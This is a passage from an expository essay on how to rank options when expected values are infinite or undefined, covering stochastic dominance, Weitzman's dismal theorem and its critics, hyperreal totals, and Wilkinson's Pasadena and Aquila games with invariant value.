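Even a flawless version would be of limited use here, because the probabilities may not be small. If the singular model has only 1 percent of the weight, the paths that have blown up by year 50 still have a combined probability 50 times as high as Buffon's threshold. Many researchers would give it far more weight. The AI 2027 forecasters put 45 percent on their faster-than-exponential curve, and lasting acceleration occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues against dismissing warnings about AI as a bet on tiny probabilities, since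 the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism.

However, a forecaster can assign a 45 percent probability to accelerating growth and a one-in-a-trillion probability to growth that literally reaches infinity. Ignoring small probabilities would then remove the infinity, but the expected value would still depend on the ceiling assumed for growth.

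Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that we sometimes have good epistemic reasons to treat very low probabilities as zero. Such estimates can be unreliable, but that isn't always a reason to round them down. In Ord and colleagues' example, doubt about an estimate of one in a billion raises the probability to one in a million.

### Comparing chances level by level

Some choices can be made without an expected value. One option *stochastically dominates* another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. Tarsney gives the example of two tickets for the same coin toss, one paying $1 on heads and the other $2 on tails. The second ticket pays nothing if the coin lands heads, but it dominates because both tickets have the same chance of paying at least $1 and only the second can pay $2.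 Almost every theory of rational choice rules out choosing a dominated option.

This settles several cases that expected value could not:

- Eradicating a disease adds 1 to every outcome, so it dominates doing nothing, even when both have an infinite expected value.
- A policy that makes an infinitely good outcome almost certain dominates one that leaves it a one-in-a-million chance, if the alternative is the same finite outcome under both.
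- Raising the chance of human control over AI from 90 to 99 percent makes every level of benefit more likely and every level of harm less likely. It dominates although both expected values are undefined.

Dominance can sometimes rank options even when some outcomes are missing. Tarsney shows that if two options have the same chance of an outcome that can't be compared with anything else, one can still dominate the other because of the remaining outcomes. So if two policies have the same chance of having passed t* and the same unknown world follows, we can compare them on the paths that haven't passed t*. This doesn't work for a policy that brings the explosion forward by a year, because that changes how many paths have passed t*.

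Dominance doesn't rank the options in most trade-offs. If one policy gives 10 for certain and another gives 9 with a 1 percent chance of an infinite good, neither dominates, so either choice is permissible. A single small exception can also break a dominance relation. Suppose one version of the St Petersburg game pays $1 less than another if heads first comes up on the hundredth flip, and $1 more in every other case. Nearly everyone would prefer the first version, but it doesn't dominate the second.

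Tarsney argues that dominance becomes much more demanding once people account for their uncertainty about the rest of the world. Consider a gamble that saves two lives or causes one death, with equal chances. On its own it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing can't cause a death. But suppose we care about the total value in the universe and are very unsure what it is. For any given total, if we would otherwise fall short by up to two lives, the gamble has a 50 percent chance of getting us there. If we would otherwise exceed it by less than one life, the gamble has a 50 percent chance of dropping us below it. If totals that close together are about equally likely, the first case is about twice as likely as the second, because it covers twice as wide a range. The gamble therefore improves our chances of reaching every total.

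In the next table, the gamble has a 50 percent chance of causing one death, and the uncertainty about everything else has a 95 percent range of plus or minus 500 lives.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success needed for a higher expected value | Chance of success needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

Dominance requires almost the same choices as expected value for ordinary gambles, but it allows more freedom with long shots. Tarsney estimates that if our uncertainty about the universe spans about a billion lives, dominance permits us to save one life for certain rather than take a chance well below one in a billion of an astronomical gain. Wider uncertainty lowers this probability threshold.

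The same reasoning sets a finite minimum on what we should give up for a 1 percent chance of an infinite good. This minimum is slightly above 10 units in one of Tarsney's examples, whereas maximizing expected value would require any finite sacrifice. Beyond the minimum, people may choose either way. But the minimum rises in proportion to the uncertainty about everything else, so it is 10 million units if that uncertainty is a million times as large. Our obligations would then depend on how unsure we are about distant galaxies we can never affect, which many people will find hard to accept. Tarsney also admits that the argument needs a theory for comparing infinite worlds if the universe contains infinite value whatever we do.

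### Reporting results model by model

If one option dominates another under each model, it also dominates under any mixture of the models, provided that the choice doesn't affect which model is true. People who disagree about how much weight the singular model deserves can still agree on what to do. A single average over the models would hide this agreement, and it would be infinite whenever the singular model had no ceiling.

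Giving the result for each model and identifying which verdicts depend on the singular model is more informative. The table compares three policies with doing nothing, at a time long after year 70. In one model, A levels off at 10, and in the other it follows the hyperbola until it reaches a ceiling of M.

| Policy | Gain if A levels off at 10 | Gain in the singular model | Does the verdict depend on the singular model? |
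|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicate a disease, adding 1 to every outcome | 1 | 1 | no |
| Raise the chance of control over AI from 90 to 99 percent | 1.8 | 0.18M | no, but the size of the gain does |
| Give up 5 units to make reaching the final level, instead of zero, one percentage point more likely | −4.9 | 0.01M − 5 | yes, if M is above 500 |

A useful report would also include what someone has to believe to support the last policy. With a 50 percent weight on the singular model, the policy is worthwhile if the ceiling M is above 990. With a 1 percent weight, M has to be above about 49,000. This shows that supporters and opponents disagree about the weight and the ceiling, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt the policy.

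Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models are independent. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for giving three arguments that it wouldn't create a dangerous black hole, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one fails. First, any black hole should evaporate at once. If that is wrong, it should keep an electric charge, and the Earth's survival under bombardment by cosmic rays would then be evidence that such black holes are harmless. If that fails too, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Agreement between two growth curves fitted to the same output figures is much weaker evidence, because an error in those figures would affect both.

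## What did climate economists do when an expected loss came out infinite?

In 2009, Martin Weitzman of Harvard published what became known as the dismal theorem. Under its assumptions, a small chance that consumption collapses makes the expected loss infinite, so a standard cost-benefit calculation puts an infinite price on protecting the future. Climate economists had to give up the conclusion, the probabilities or their measure of value. A growth singularity poses a similar choice, although its infinity comes from a gain.

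### Utility near zero consumption

The utility function that keeps utility finite when consumption is infinite also helps make the expected loss infinite. With γ = 2, utility in Jones's version is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It never exceeds 7, but it has no lower limit. It is 6 at today's consumption, zero at a seventh of that, −93 at a hundredth and −993 at a thousandth. No value of γ keeps utility finite both as consumption falls toward zero and as it grows without limit.

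| γ | Utility as consumption falls to zero | Utility as consumption grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | finite | infinite |
| 1 | minus infinity | infinite |
| Above 1 | minus infinity | finite |

Weitzman's theorem concerns *marginal* utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, which is proportional to c^(−γ). With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of today's consumption, and a million times as much to someone with a thousandth. Marginal utility rises without limit as consumption falls to zero even when γ is below 1.

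### From uncertain growth to an infinite price

The economist John Geweke had already warned in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that expected utility with this kind of function is "fragile", because a small change in beliefs about growth can make it infinite. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. With γ = 2, average marginal utility in the future is then e^(2s²) times today's. This multiple is finite but rises steeply with s, from 1.6 at s = 0.5 to 7.4 at s = 1, about 3,000 at s = 2 and 66 million at s = 3.

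In reality, people have to estimate s from past data, and no finite amount of data rules out a large s. If the probability of a large s falls only as a power of s, it falls more slowly than e^(2s²) grows, so the average of e^(2s²) over all possible s is infinite.

Averaging over s also changes the distribution of Y from a normal distribution to a Student's t-distribution. The two are similar in the middle, but the t-distribution has equally heavy tails on both sides, which fall only as a power of Y. Expected utility is therefore minus infinity if γ is above 1, because of possible collapses, and plus infinity if γ is below 1, because of possible booms. With logarithmic utility, expected utility stays finite, given a few observations.

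Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, extended this result well beyond the normal distribution. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Each 1 percent fall in consumption raises marginal utility by at least some fixed percentage, all the way down to zero.
- People have to infer the spread of growth, s, from n observations.
- Before seeing the data, they give large values of s a probability that falls as s^(−k).

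The tail of Y then falls as a power law with exponent n + k, so the price of a sure unit of future consumption is infinite in units of present consumption. More data or stronger prior beliefs make the tail steeper, but never steep enough to make that price finite.

However, they can confine the source of the infinity to extremely low levels of consumption. Suppose γ = 2 and past growth was fairly steady. If n + k is 10, lower levels of consumption add less and less to the average until consumption falls to about 0.7 percent of today's, and below that they add more and more. If n + k is 50, the turning point is about a hundred-billionth of today's consumption, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent a year for somebody who now spends $40,000.

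Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, points out that another common method of choosing prior beliefs makes the probability of large values of s fall exponentially, and suggests that this would thin the tail. It does, but the price in the example with normal growth is still infinite, because e^(2s²) also outgrows any exponential. The price would be finite only if people were even more confident that s isn't large.

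Weitzman thought nobody could have such confidence about climate change. He combined 22 studies of how much warming follows from doubling carbon dioxide, allowed for further releases of greenhouse gases from thawing soils, and put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 percent and above 20°C at about 1 percent. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

### A floor under consumption

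To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people count as dead and have zero utility. This minimum depends on how much they would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Let V be the value of a life as a multiple of consumption, so that V = 100 means giving up 1 percent of consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk. (Weitzman writes this as λ.) Then

D = [1 + (γ − 1)V]^(−1/(γ − 1))

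With γ = 2, this is 1/(1 + V). Weitzman roughly estimates V at 100 for an individual life, but thinks it should be much larger for the survival of civilisation. The next table shows the share of present consumption worth paying, with γ = 2 and no discounting, to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life.

| V | Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Share worth paying |
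|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/101 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 1/10,001 | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83 percent figure, and the others follow from the same utility function. All three figures are finite, but they would lead to very different policies, and nobody knows which V is right for a civilisation.

### Are the conditions too special?

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, responded within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters but argues that the theorem's conditions are too narrow for it to apply widely.

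Nordhaus's later paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) illustrates the problem using the example of building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners might consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They could then repeat the calculation, including rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance levels off, the tail matters only up to a point. If it keeps rising, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best policy, which is the situation Weitzman describes.

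Whether average marginal utility is finite depends on both the tail and γ. If the chance that consumption falls below a low level c shrinks in proportion to c^p, it is finite when p is above γ. Nordhaus estimated p from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent, which include the collapse of Liberia's economy. Both estimates are high enough for γ = 2, but the second is too low for γ = 3.

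This is useful evidence about national disasters but weak evidence about a global one. A country in crisis can get trade and aid from its neighbours, but the whole world can't. Weitzman's argument also concerns outcomes far worse than any in the data. In his model, the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption c, so the chance of an extreme collapse falls much more slowly than any power of c.

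Nordhaus also objected to the utility function, which makes zero consumption infinitely bad. On that assumption, we should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so they evidently don't treat extinction as infinitely bad.

Another criticism is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, they are equally likely under every policy and so give no reason to choose one over another. The expected loss from them cancels out of the comparison, as a ceiling does when two policies have the same chance of reaching it, but only if that loss is finite, because an infinite loss minus an infinite loss is undefined.

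Nordhaus used ice-core data to argue that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide can't exceed about 12°C. But a limit on temperature doesn't put a limit on the harm. At 10°C of warming, his climate model predicts a 19 percent loss of consumption, while a formula used by the economist Robert Pindyck gives 91 percent.

### Putting a limit on marginal utility

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) allows that the tail may be heavy but rejects infinite marginal utility, because zero consumption usually means death, which is very bad but not infinitely bad.

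Pindyck compares two distributions for warming this century that each give roughly a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 20°C is 1 in 22,000 under the distribution with a thin, exponential tail and 1.7 percent under the one with a heavy tail. Consumption is 1/(1 + T), where T is the warming in degrees. The next table uses Pindyck's formulas with γ = 2 and assumes that marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to a given level.

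| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Average marginal utility, thin tail | Average marginal utility, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 1/11 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1/21 | 13.0 | 21 |
| 1/101 | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1/1,001 | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

In the first row, the thin tail gives the higher value and would justify more spending on prevention. The thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely, and such a strict limit means that extreme warming counts for little more than moderate warming. Pindyck concludes that economists have paid too much attention to whether a tail is heavy and too little to how bad the outcomes in it are.

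The last three rows support Weitzman. Lowering the minimum consumption level from 1/101 (V = 100) to 1/1,001 (V = 1,000) raises the heavy-tailed average almost fivefold, while the thin-tailed average hardly changes after the second row. So a limit always gives a finite answer, but with a heavy tail the answer is reliable only if people know where the limit is.

Pindyck adds that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes. If there were twelve, and each on its own justified spending 10 percent of income, preventing them all would take 120 percent of income. The problem is worse if the expected losses are infinite, since each would then justify spending almost everything. Weitzman lists asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among the other possible catastrophes, and admits that the case for ranking climate change above them may rest on little more than intuition.

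### The price of the first unit

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that Weitzman's theorem doesn't imply that society should give up nearly all its income, although some people, including Pindyck, read it that way. Weitzman's infinite price applies to a vanishingly small amount of consumption delivered to the future with certainty. It implies that society should send something, but doesn't determine how much.

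Suppose that future consumption has a 99 percent chance of equaling today's and a 1 percent chance of being zero. With γ = 2 and no discounting, the first unit guaranteed to reach the future is infinitely valuable because it might go to people who have nothing. But once those people are certain to have something, further units are worth less. The best amount to send is 13 percent of today's consumption. If the chance of zero consumption is one in a million, the best amount is 0.6 percent.

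This shows that an infinite expectation can come from evaluating a tiny change when the decision is about a large one. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. Policies to reduce emissions mostly change the probabilities of different outcomes, and may leave some chance of disaster however much we spend.

For example, suppose that the probability density of high temperatures falls as T^(−2) under every policy and that consumption falls as T^(−2) as the temperature rises. Expected utility is then finite only if γ is below 1.5. If consumption instead falls as T^(−6.7), as in Millner's reading of Weitzman's estimate, γ must be below 1.15. With γ = 2, the expected loss is again infinite in both cases.

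Physics may keep the expected loss finite, because extreme warming takes a very long time. In a simple model that Millner describes, warming by any given date has an upper limit, even if eventual warming has a heavy tail. But consumption might reach zero at a finite temperature. If γ is 1 or more, any chance of that makes the expected loss infinite, even without the heavy tail.

### Choosing another welfare function

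Millner concludes that the main problem is the utility function and proposes replacing it with one that also stays finite at zero consumption:

u(c) = −(ν + c/γ)^(1 − γ), up to a positive scale factor, for γ above 1

The constant ν (nu) works like a small reserve that people can never lose. If it is above zero, utility and marginal utility are both finite when c is zero, and utility still has a maximum when c is infinite.

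The result depends on ν, as Weitzman's depends on V. In a heavy-tailed example with γ = 4, Millner finds that reducing ν from 1 to 0.001 raises the price of a sure future unit by a factor of about 100 million. The exact value of ν matters little above 1. Millner therefore considers a ν above 1 promising, but acknowledges that the choice needs a moral justification as well as a mathematical one.

Even if each person's utility is finite at zero consumption, total utility may not be. If people differ in how strongly they fear losses, and there is no limit to how strong this fear can be, the most fearful may dominate the total, however few they are. In one version of Millner's model, where the strength of this fear has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, total utility becomes minus infinity when consumption falls below about 27 percent of today's level. The same problem arises in averaging over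 moral theories when one of them has no limit on value.

Millner also criticises economists for assuming that consumption per person could fall to zero while the population stays the same, when in reality people would die. A theory that adds up the value of the lives people actually live can treat extinction as the loss of those lives, which is a finite loss if the population and the future are finite.

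### Weitzman's answer and the later debate

*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) agrees that nobody would pay 100 percent of output to prevent a climate catastrophe, but insists that the infinity is "trying to tell us something important". Economists can remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail of the probability distribution, but the result then depends heavily on how they do it. Weitzman also finds it suspicious that standard climate models lead to nearly the same policy advice whatever economists assume about disasters, when greenhouse gases are rising far above any level in an 800,000-year record.

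Weitzman recommends that economists keep doing cost-benefit analysis, but try many assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell policymakers when the results disagree. He doesn't defend the literal conclusion of the theorem. In a journal symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) says he is much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

Later work moved in that direction. *A tale of tails* (2011), for instance, uses a climate-economy model to calculate the social cost of carbon dioxide under thin, intermediate and heavy tails, for both warming and the damage it causes. Economists therefore kept using expected values but stopped treating one choice of tail as obviously correct, and they didn't agree on how to value the worst outcomes.

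### How close is the comparison with singular growth?

In both cases, the infinity can come from combining a tail with a measure of value that is unbounded in the tail's direction. Weitzman's tail is heavier than the tail of a hyperbola with an uncertain blow-up date. Before any path has passed t*, the probability that log A exceeds y falls exponentially with y for the hyperbola, but the probability in Weitzman's tail falls only as a power. A γ slightly below 1 can therefore keep average utility finite for the hyperbola, but not for Weitzman's tail on the gains side.

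A limit affects the answer similarly in both cases, but it can matter even more for gains than for losses. In Pindyck's heavy-tailed example, lowering the minimum consumption level about tenfold, from 1/101 to 1/1,001, raises the average less than fivefold. In the running example, once some paths have passed t*, raising the ceiling M tenfold raises the expected value of A almost tenfold.

There is more evidence about where to limit losses than gains. Consumption can't fall below zero, and people's choices about risky jobs and safety equipment show roughly how they value avoiding death. Nobody makes comparable choices about consuming a trillion times as much as today. But evidence about individual deaths doesn't settle how bad losing a civilisation would be.

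Horowitz and Lange's solution removes the infinite loss by guaranteeing future people a minimum. It doesn't work for an infinite gain, because the equivalent would be to guarantee that the future never gets too good, and nobody wants that. The two infinities also have opposite implications for policy, since an infinite loss justifies almost any sacrifice to avoid it, while an infinite gain justifies almost any risk to obtain it.

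Climate models describe consumption on every date, while a singular growth model gives no outcomes after t*. The missing outcomes could include extreme poverty as well as extreme wealth, so a moral argument about a growth explosion may need limits for both very high and very low consumption. With γ = 1, a chance of infinite consumption and a chance of zero consumption together make expected utility undefined. With γ = 2, the utility gain from infinite consumption is finite, but the loss from zero consumption is still infinite.

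We can fix this for utility per person by counting death as zero and assuming that nothing is worse. Even then, average utility in year 50 of the running example with an uncertain t* could be well below today's 6 or above it, depending on what follows the blow-up, so the model doesn't show whether the explosion would make people better or worse off.

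## Can options be ranked when their expected values are infinite or undefined?

Climate economists got finite answers by changing how they valued outcomes or how likely they thought the worst ones were. Some philosophers instead keep the values and probabilities and change the rule for comparing options. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) favours this approach because bounded utility forces people to change their values, even in finite choices, to avoid a merely technical problem.

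*Surreal Decisions* (2021) illustrates the problem with two coin flips that both yield infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first yields 10,000 and the second yields −10,000. The first is plainly better, but both have the same infinite expected value.

### Comparing totals that both diverge

In the running example, A = 50/(50 − t) and the total value up to t* is infinite. Suppose a policy eradicates a disease and adds 1 unit of value every year. By year 49, the total is 196 without the policy and 245 with it. By year 49.9, the totals are 311 and 361, and by year 49.99 they are 426 and 476. Both totals grow without limit, but the gap between them approaches 50. The policy is therefore worth 50 units, and it would still be worthwhile if it also destroyed 20 units of value.

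This works if the gap settles at a fixed number or grows without limit in one direction, but not if it keeps swinging. Suppose a rival path runs 50 percent above the hyperbola from year 49 to year 49.9, 50 percent below it from then to year 49.99, and so on. Each stretch adds 115 to the original total, so the gap rises to 58 units and falls back to zero infinitely often before year 50. The method therefore can't rank the two paths.

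Paths with different blow-up dates are harder to compare. We can compare them at each date until one blows up, or at each level of A, using the value each path has accumulated by the time it reaches that level.

| Change to the running example | Gain, matched by date | Gain, matched by level of A |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 unit of value every year | 50 | 50 |
| Make all growth happen a year earlier | infinite | −1.0 |
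| Double k, so that t* is year 25 | infinite | minus infinity |

The second row repeats two results for an advancement. The gain is infinite if the calculation stops both paths in year 49, and −1.0 if the end also comes a year earlier. Doubling k halves the time A spends at each level, and this faster growth is infinitely good on one method and infinitely bad on the other. Neither result is credible, because both methods leave out what happens after the blow-up.

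Ord assigns infinite totals values from the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal can be represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... represents an infinite number called ω (omega). The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... has running totals of 1, 2, 3, ..., so it equals ω, while 2 + 2 + 2 + ... equals 2ω. The St Petersburg game is worth ω dollars, and adding $100 to every prize makes it worth $100 more, apart from an infinitely small difference.

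When a total diverges at t*, Ord stops adding at a time 1/ω before t*. In the running example, the total is then 50 log(50ω), and eradicating the disease adds 50. Making growth happen a year earlier changes the total by −1.0, the same result as matching by level, because each path is cut off equally close to its own t*. So even with these more precise numbers, we still need to specify what happens after t*.

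Hyperreal numbers don't settle every infinite sum. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. Whether the sum is positive depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals, so Ord treats the question as having no definite answer. But adding 7 to one of the terms raises the sum by 7 whatever the choice, and a decision often requires knowing only the difference between two sums.

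### Infinite worlds

Tarsney and Wilkinson apply comparison by differences to whole universes. They add up value over *locations*, which might be people or points in space and time. Suppose the first three people have welfare levels of 0, 1 and 1 in one world and 1, 0 and 0 in another, and each of the infinitely many other people has a level of 1 in both. Both totals are infinite. Subtracting each person's level in the second world from their level in the first gives −1, 1, 1, and then zero for everyone else, so the first world is better by 1. Because people have no natural order, the sum of the differences must be the same in whatever order we add them.

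One approach to comparing gambles multiplies each value a location might have by the change in its probability. If an action leaves the prospects of distant galaxies unchanged, those galaxies don't affect the comparison, even if they contain infinitely many people. So the rest of an infinite universe needn't affect ordinary decisions, or the longtermist argument in its usual finite form.

The method also handles some actions with infinite effects. If an endless population would certainly be happy, raising the chance that it will exist from 50 to 51 percent is an infinite improvement. But the method gives no verdict if half of those people would have welfare levels of 1 and the other half −1. It also can't rank institutions that give people welfare levels of 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on against institutions that give them 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on, since infinitely many people would do better under each.

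Tarsney and Wilkinson also report that no method can keep all the principles that seem obvious in finite cases. For example, judging worlds person by person can conflict with judging them date by date. Suppose an endless line of immortal people are all happy at first, and each day the next person becomes sad for good. On any date only finitely many are sad, but each person is happy for a limited time and then sad for ever. If happiness and sadness are swapped, the world is better for every person but worse on every date. Matching growth paths by date or by level leads to a similar conflict.

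If infinite effects are comparable, they strengthen the case for longtermism, since almost all of them would lie in the far future. Tarsney and Wilkinson think the greater danger is that infinite effects would make most of our important options incomparable. People might then stop adding up value impartially. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider the alternatives worse, including discounting the future and ignoring small probabilities, but they admit that nobody has yet found the correct way to extend impartial addition to infinite worlds.

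### Why not simply rule infinities out?

Assigning zero probability to infinite outcomes is hard to defend as a general policy, though it is tempting for growth models because the people who build them don't expect an infinity. Some leading theories in cosmology describe an infinite universe, and someone who gave those theories zero probability could never change their mind, whatever astronomers found. That person would also have to regard research into the theories as pointless. Giving the theories any probability above zero brings the infinities back into the expected value.

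People also have firm opinions about some infinite cases. An endless paradise is better than an endless hell, and a moral theory that can't rank them is incomplete. A more moderate view is that an infinity makes sense only as the limit of finite calculations, and that we must state how we approach the limit. This view suits growth models well. But matching by date and matching by level are both ways of approaching the limit, and the view gives no basis for choosing between them.

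Ruling out infinite outcomes wouldn't be enough anyway, because an expected value can be undefined when every outcome is finite.

### The Pasadena game

As in the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the stake is 2^n/n dollars, which the player wins if n is odd and loses if n is even. The player therefore wins $2, loses $2, wins $2.67 or loses $4 if heads first comes up on the first, second, third or fourth flip. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

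1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

The sum is 0.69 in that order. It is 1.04 if we take two gains before each loss, and 0.35 if we take two losses after each gain. We can get any total by changing the order, and nothing in the game makes one order correct.

The expected value of the Pasadena game is undefined. Hájek and Nover, in *Perplexing expectations*, consider this game even more troublesome than the St Petersburg game, whose infinite expectation at least ranks above every finite one. The Altadena game uses the same coin flips as the Pasadena game and pays a dollar more in every case, but Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, points out that standard theory can't rank it higher.

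### A future without a singularity

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that real decisions have the same defect if we accept three moral premises:

- *Impartiality*: a life counts the same whenever and wherever someone lives it.
- *Additivity*: one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when the total value of the lives in it is at least as great.
- *Expected value theory*: the best option is the one with the highest expected total.

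One argument is that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game for moral stakes, and any chance of that would make the expected value of the whole future undefined. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this argument, because we may be entitled to say we know that nobody ever will.

The main argument uses a model of life beyond some distant date, after which we have no specific evidence about what will happen. In this model, life has spread to many settlements, or clusters, and the expansion of the universe carries them so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster has some chance of founding a new one and some chance of dying out, independently of the rest, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. Each year's value is proportional to the number of clusters. Life in them may be good or bad on average, so the total may be positive or negative.

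Wilkinson replaces the complicated distribution this produces with a simpler one, called the Aquila game. The probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = a/(b + |v|√|v|)

where a and b are positive constants. The chance of a total beyond v falls only as 1/√v, so a total a hundred times as large is only a tenth as likely. Taken separately, the good half of the distribution has an infinite expectation and the bad half has an expectation of minus infinity. Together they have none. In the *skewed* version, good totals are more likely than bad ones, or the reverse, and the expected value is still undefined.

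This model contains no singularity. The number of clusters is finite on every date, and on average it grows at most exponentially. Replacing every hyperbolic curve with an exponential one could therefore still leave expected values undefined.

The result depends on how fast clusters multiply. Suppose each cluster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying out each year and a 0.9-in-1,000 chance of founding another. One cluster then leads to a finite average of 10,000 years of life across all clusters. If founding is more likely than dying, there is some chance that the clusters last forever and the total is infinite. Only equal rates give a heavy-tailed distribution in which every possible total is finite. But nobody knows the rates, and the average size of the total is still infinite unless we can rule out a tiny difference between them or assign it a low enough probability.

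Physical limits are a stronger objection. If there could never be more than a fixed number of clusters, and each always had some minimum chance of dying out, the expected total would be finite. Wilkinson replies that we don't know such a limit exists, since future civilisations might, for example, create new universes. This reply works for anyone who refuses to ignore small probabilities.

### Five test cases

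Wilkinson proposes five choices that an adequate rule should be able to handle. In each, the distant future is an Aquila game.

- *No Change*: someone chooses between two breakfast cereals, which lead to the same prospects. The options should be equally good.
- *Improving the Present*: saving a child adds a fixed amount to every possible total. Saving the child should be better.
- *Improving the Future*: a political campaign makes it more likely that future lives will be good, if there are any. The campaign should be better.
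- *Reducing Extinction Risk*: an intervention makes it more likely that there will be a distant future at all. It should be better if that future is more likely to be good than bad, worse if the reverse is true, and neither if the chances are equal.
- *Multifarious Changes*: an action affects the present, the chance of survival and the quality of the future together, as most real policies do. The right answer may not be obvious, but a rule should give one.

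Expected value theory alone fails all five, and can't even say that the two cereals are equally good.

Mark Colyvan's *relative expectation* compares options directly instead of valuing each one. In the version Wilkinson examines, we line up the two distributions from worst to best, match the median of one with the median of the other and so on, and average the differences. If v_X(P) is the value a fraction P of the way up option X's distribution, then X is at least as good as Y when

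∫ [v_X(P) − v_Y(P)] dP, from P = 0 to 1, is at least zero

For the child, every difference is the same positive amount, so the average difference is positive. But this rule can't compare an Aquila game with a guaranteed outcome of zero, because subtracting zero leaves the game's expectation undefined. It therefore can't rank options that change the chance of survival.

Kenny Easwaran's *weak expectation* is the number that a game's average payoff would almost certainly approach if someone played it repeatedly. The Pasadena game has one, although Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. The Aquila game has no weak expectation because its average payoff becomes less stable with more plays. Its tails are so heavy that the average of 100 plays is typically about 100 times as far from zero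 as the result of one play.

| Test case | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | Invariant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Change | equal | no verdict | equal |
| Improving the Present | better | no verdict | better |
| Improving the Future | better | no verdict | better |
| Reducing Extinction Risk | no verdict | no verdict | depends on the skew |
| Multifarious Changes | no verdict | no verdict | gives a ranking |

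### Trimming both tails

The rule in the last column is Wilkinson's preferred one. We leave out the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of ε, and the best outcomes, up to the same probability. The trimmed average is finite. We then make ε smaller and smaller, and if the average approaches a limit, that limit is the *invariant value*. In symbols, as Wilkinson writes it, the invariant value is the limit of

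∫ v(P) dP, from P = ε to 1 − ε, as ε approaches zero

For example, take a simplified game with tails as heavy as the Aquila game's. The total is equally likely to be good or bad, its size is at least 1, and the chance that its size exceeds v is 1/√v. If we trim 1 percent from each end, the remaining totals run from −2,500 to 2,500. The good ones contribute 24.5 to the average and the bad ones −24.5.

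| Trimmed from each end | Good totals | Bad totals | Even game | Even game with 1 added | Game with a 60% chance of a good total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.5 | −24.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 19.8 |
| 0.1% | 249.5 | −249.5 | 0 | 0.998 | 199.8 |
| 0.01% | 2,499.5 | −2,499.5 | 0 | 0.9998 | 1,999.8 |
| Limit | infinite | minus infinity | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The good and bad totals each grow without limit, but they cancel at every step, so the even game is worth 0. Adding 1 to every outcome makes it worth 1, which is the right answer for saving the child. The 60 percent game has no finite value, so Wilkinson compares options like it by trimming the differences between two distributions instead of trimming each distribution separately. This method combines invariant value with relative expectation and ranks the options in all five cases.

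### What invariant value costs

The equal trimming might be arbitrary. If we trimmed 2 percent of the probability from the bad end and 1 percent from the good end, the even game would score 12.5. If we trimmed a tenth as much from each end, it would score 125, and as we trimmed less and less in the same ratio, its score would grow to infinity. Wilkinson defends equal trimming because no other choice always values a symmetric gamble at its midpoint. That is a good reason if we already think equal chances of good and bad totals should cancel, but someone who gives more weight to avoiding terrible futures might not think so.

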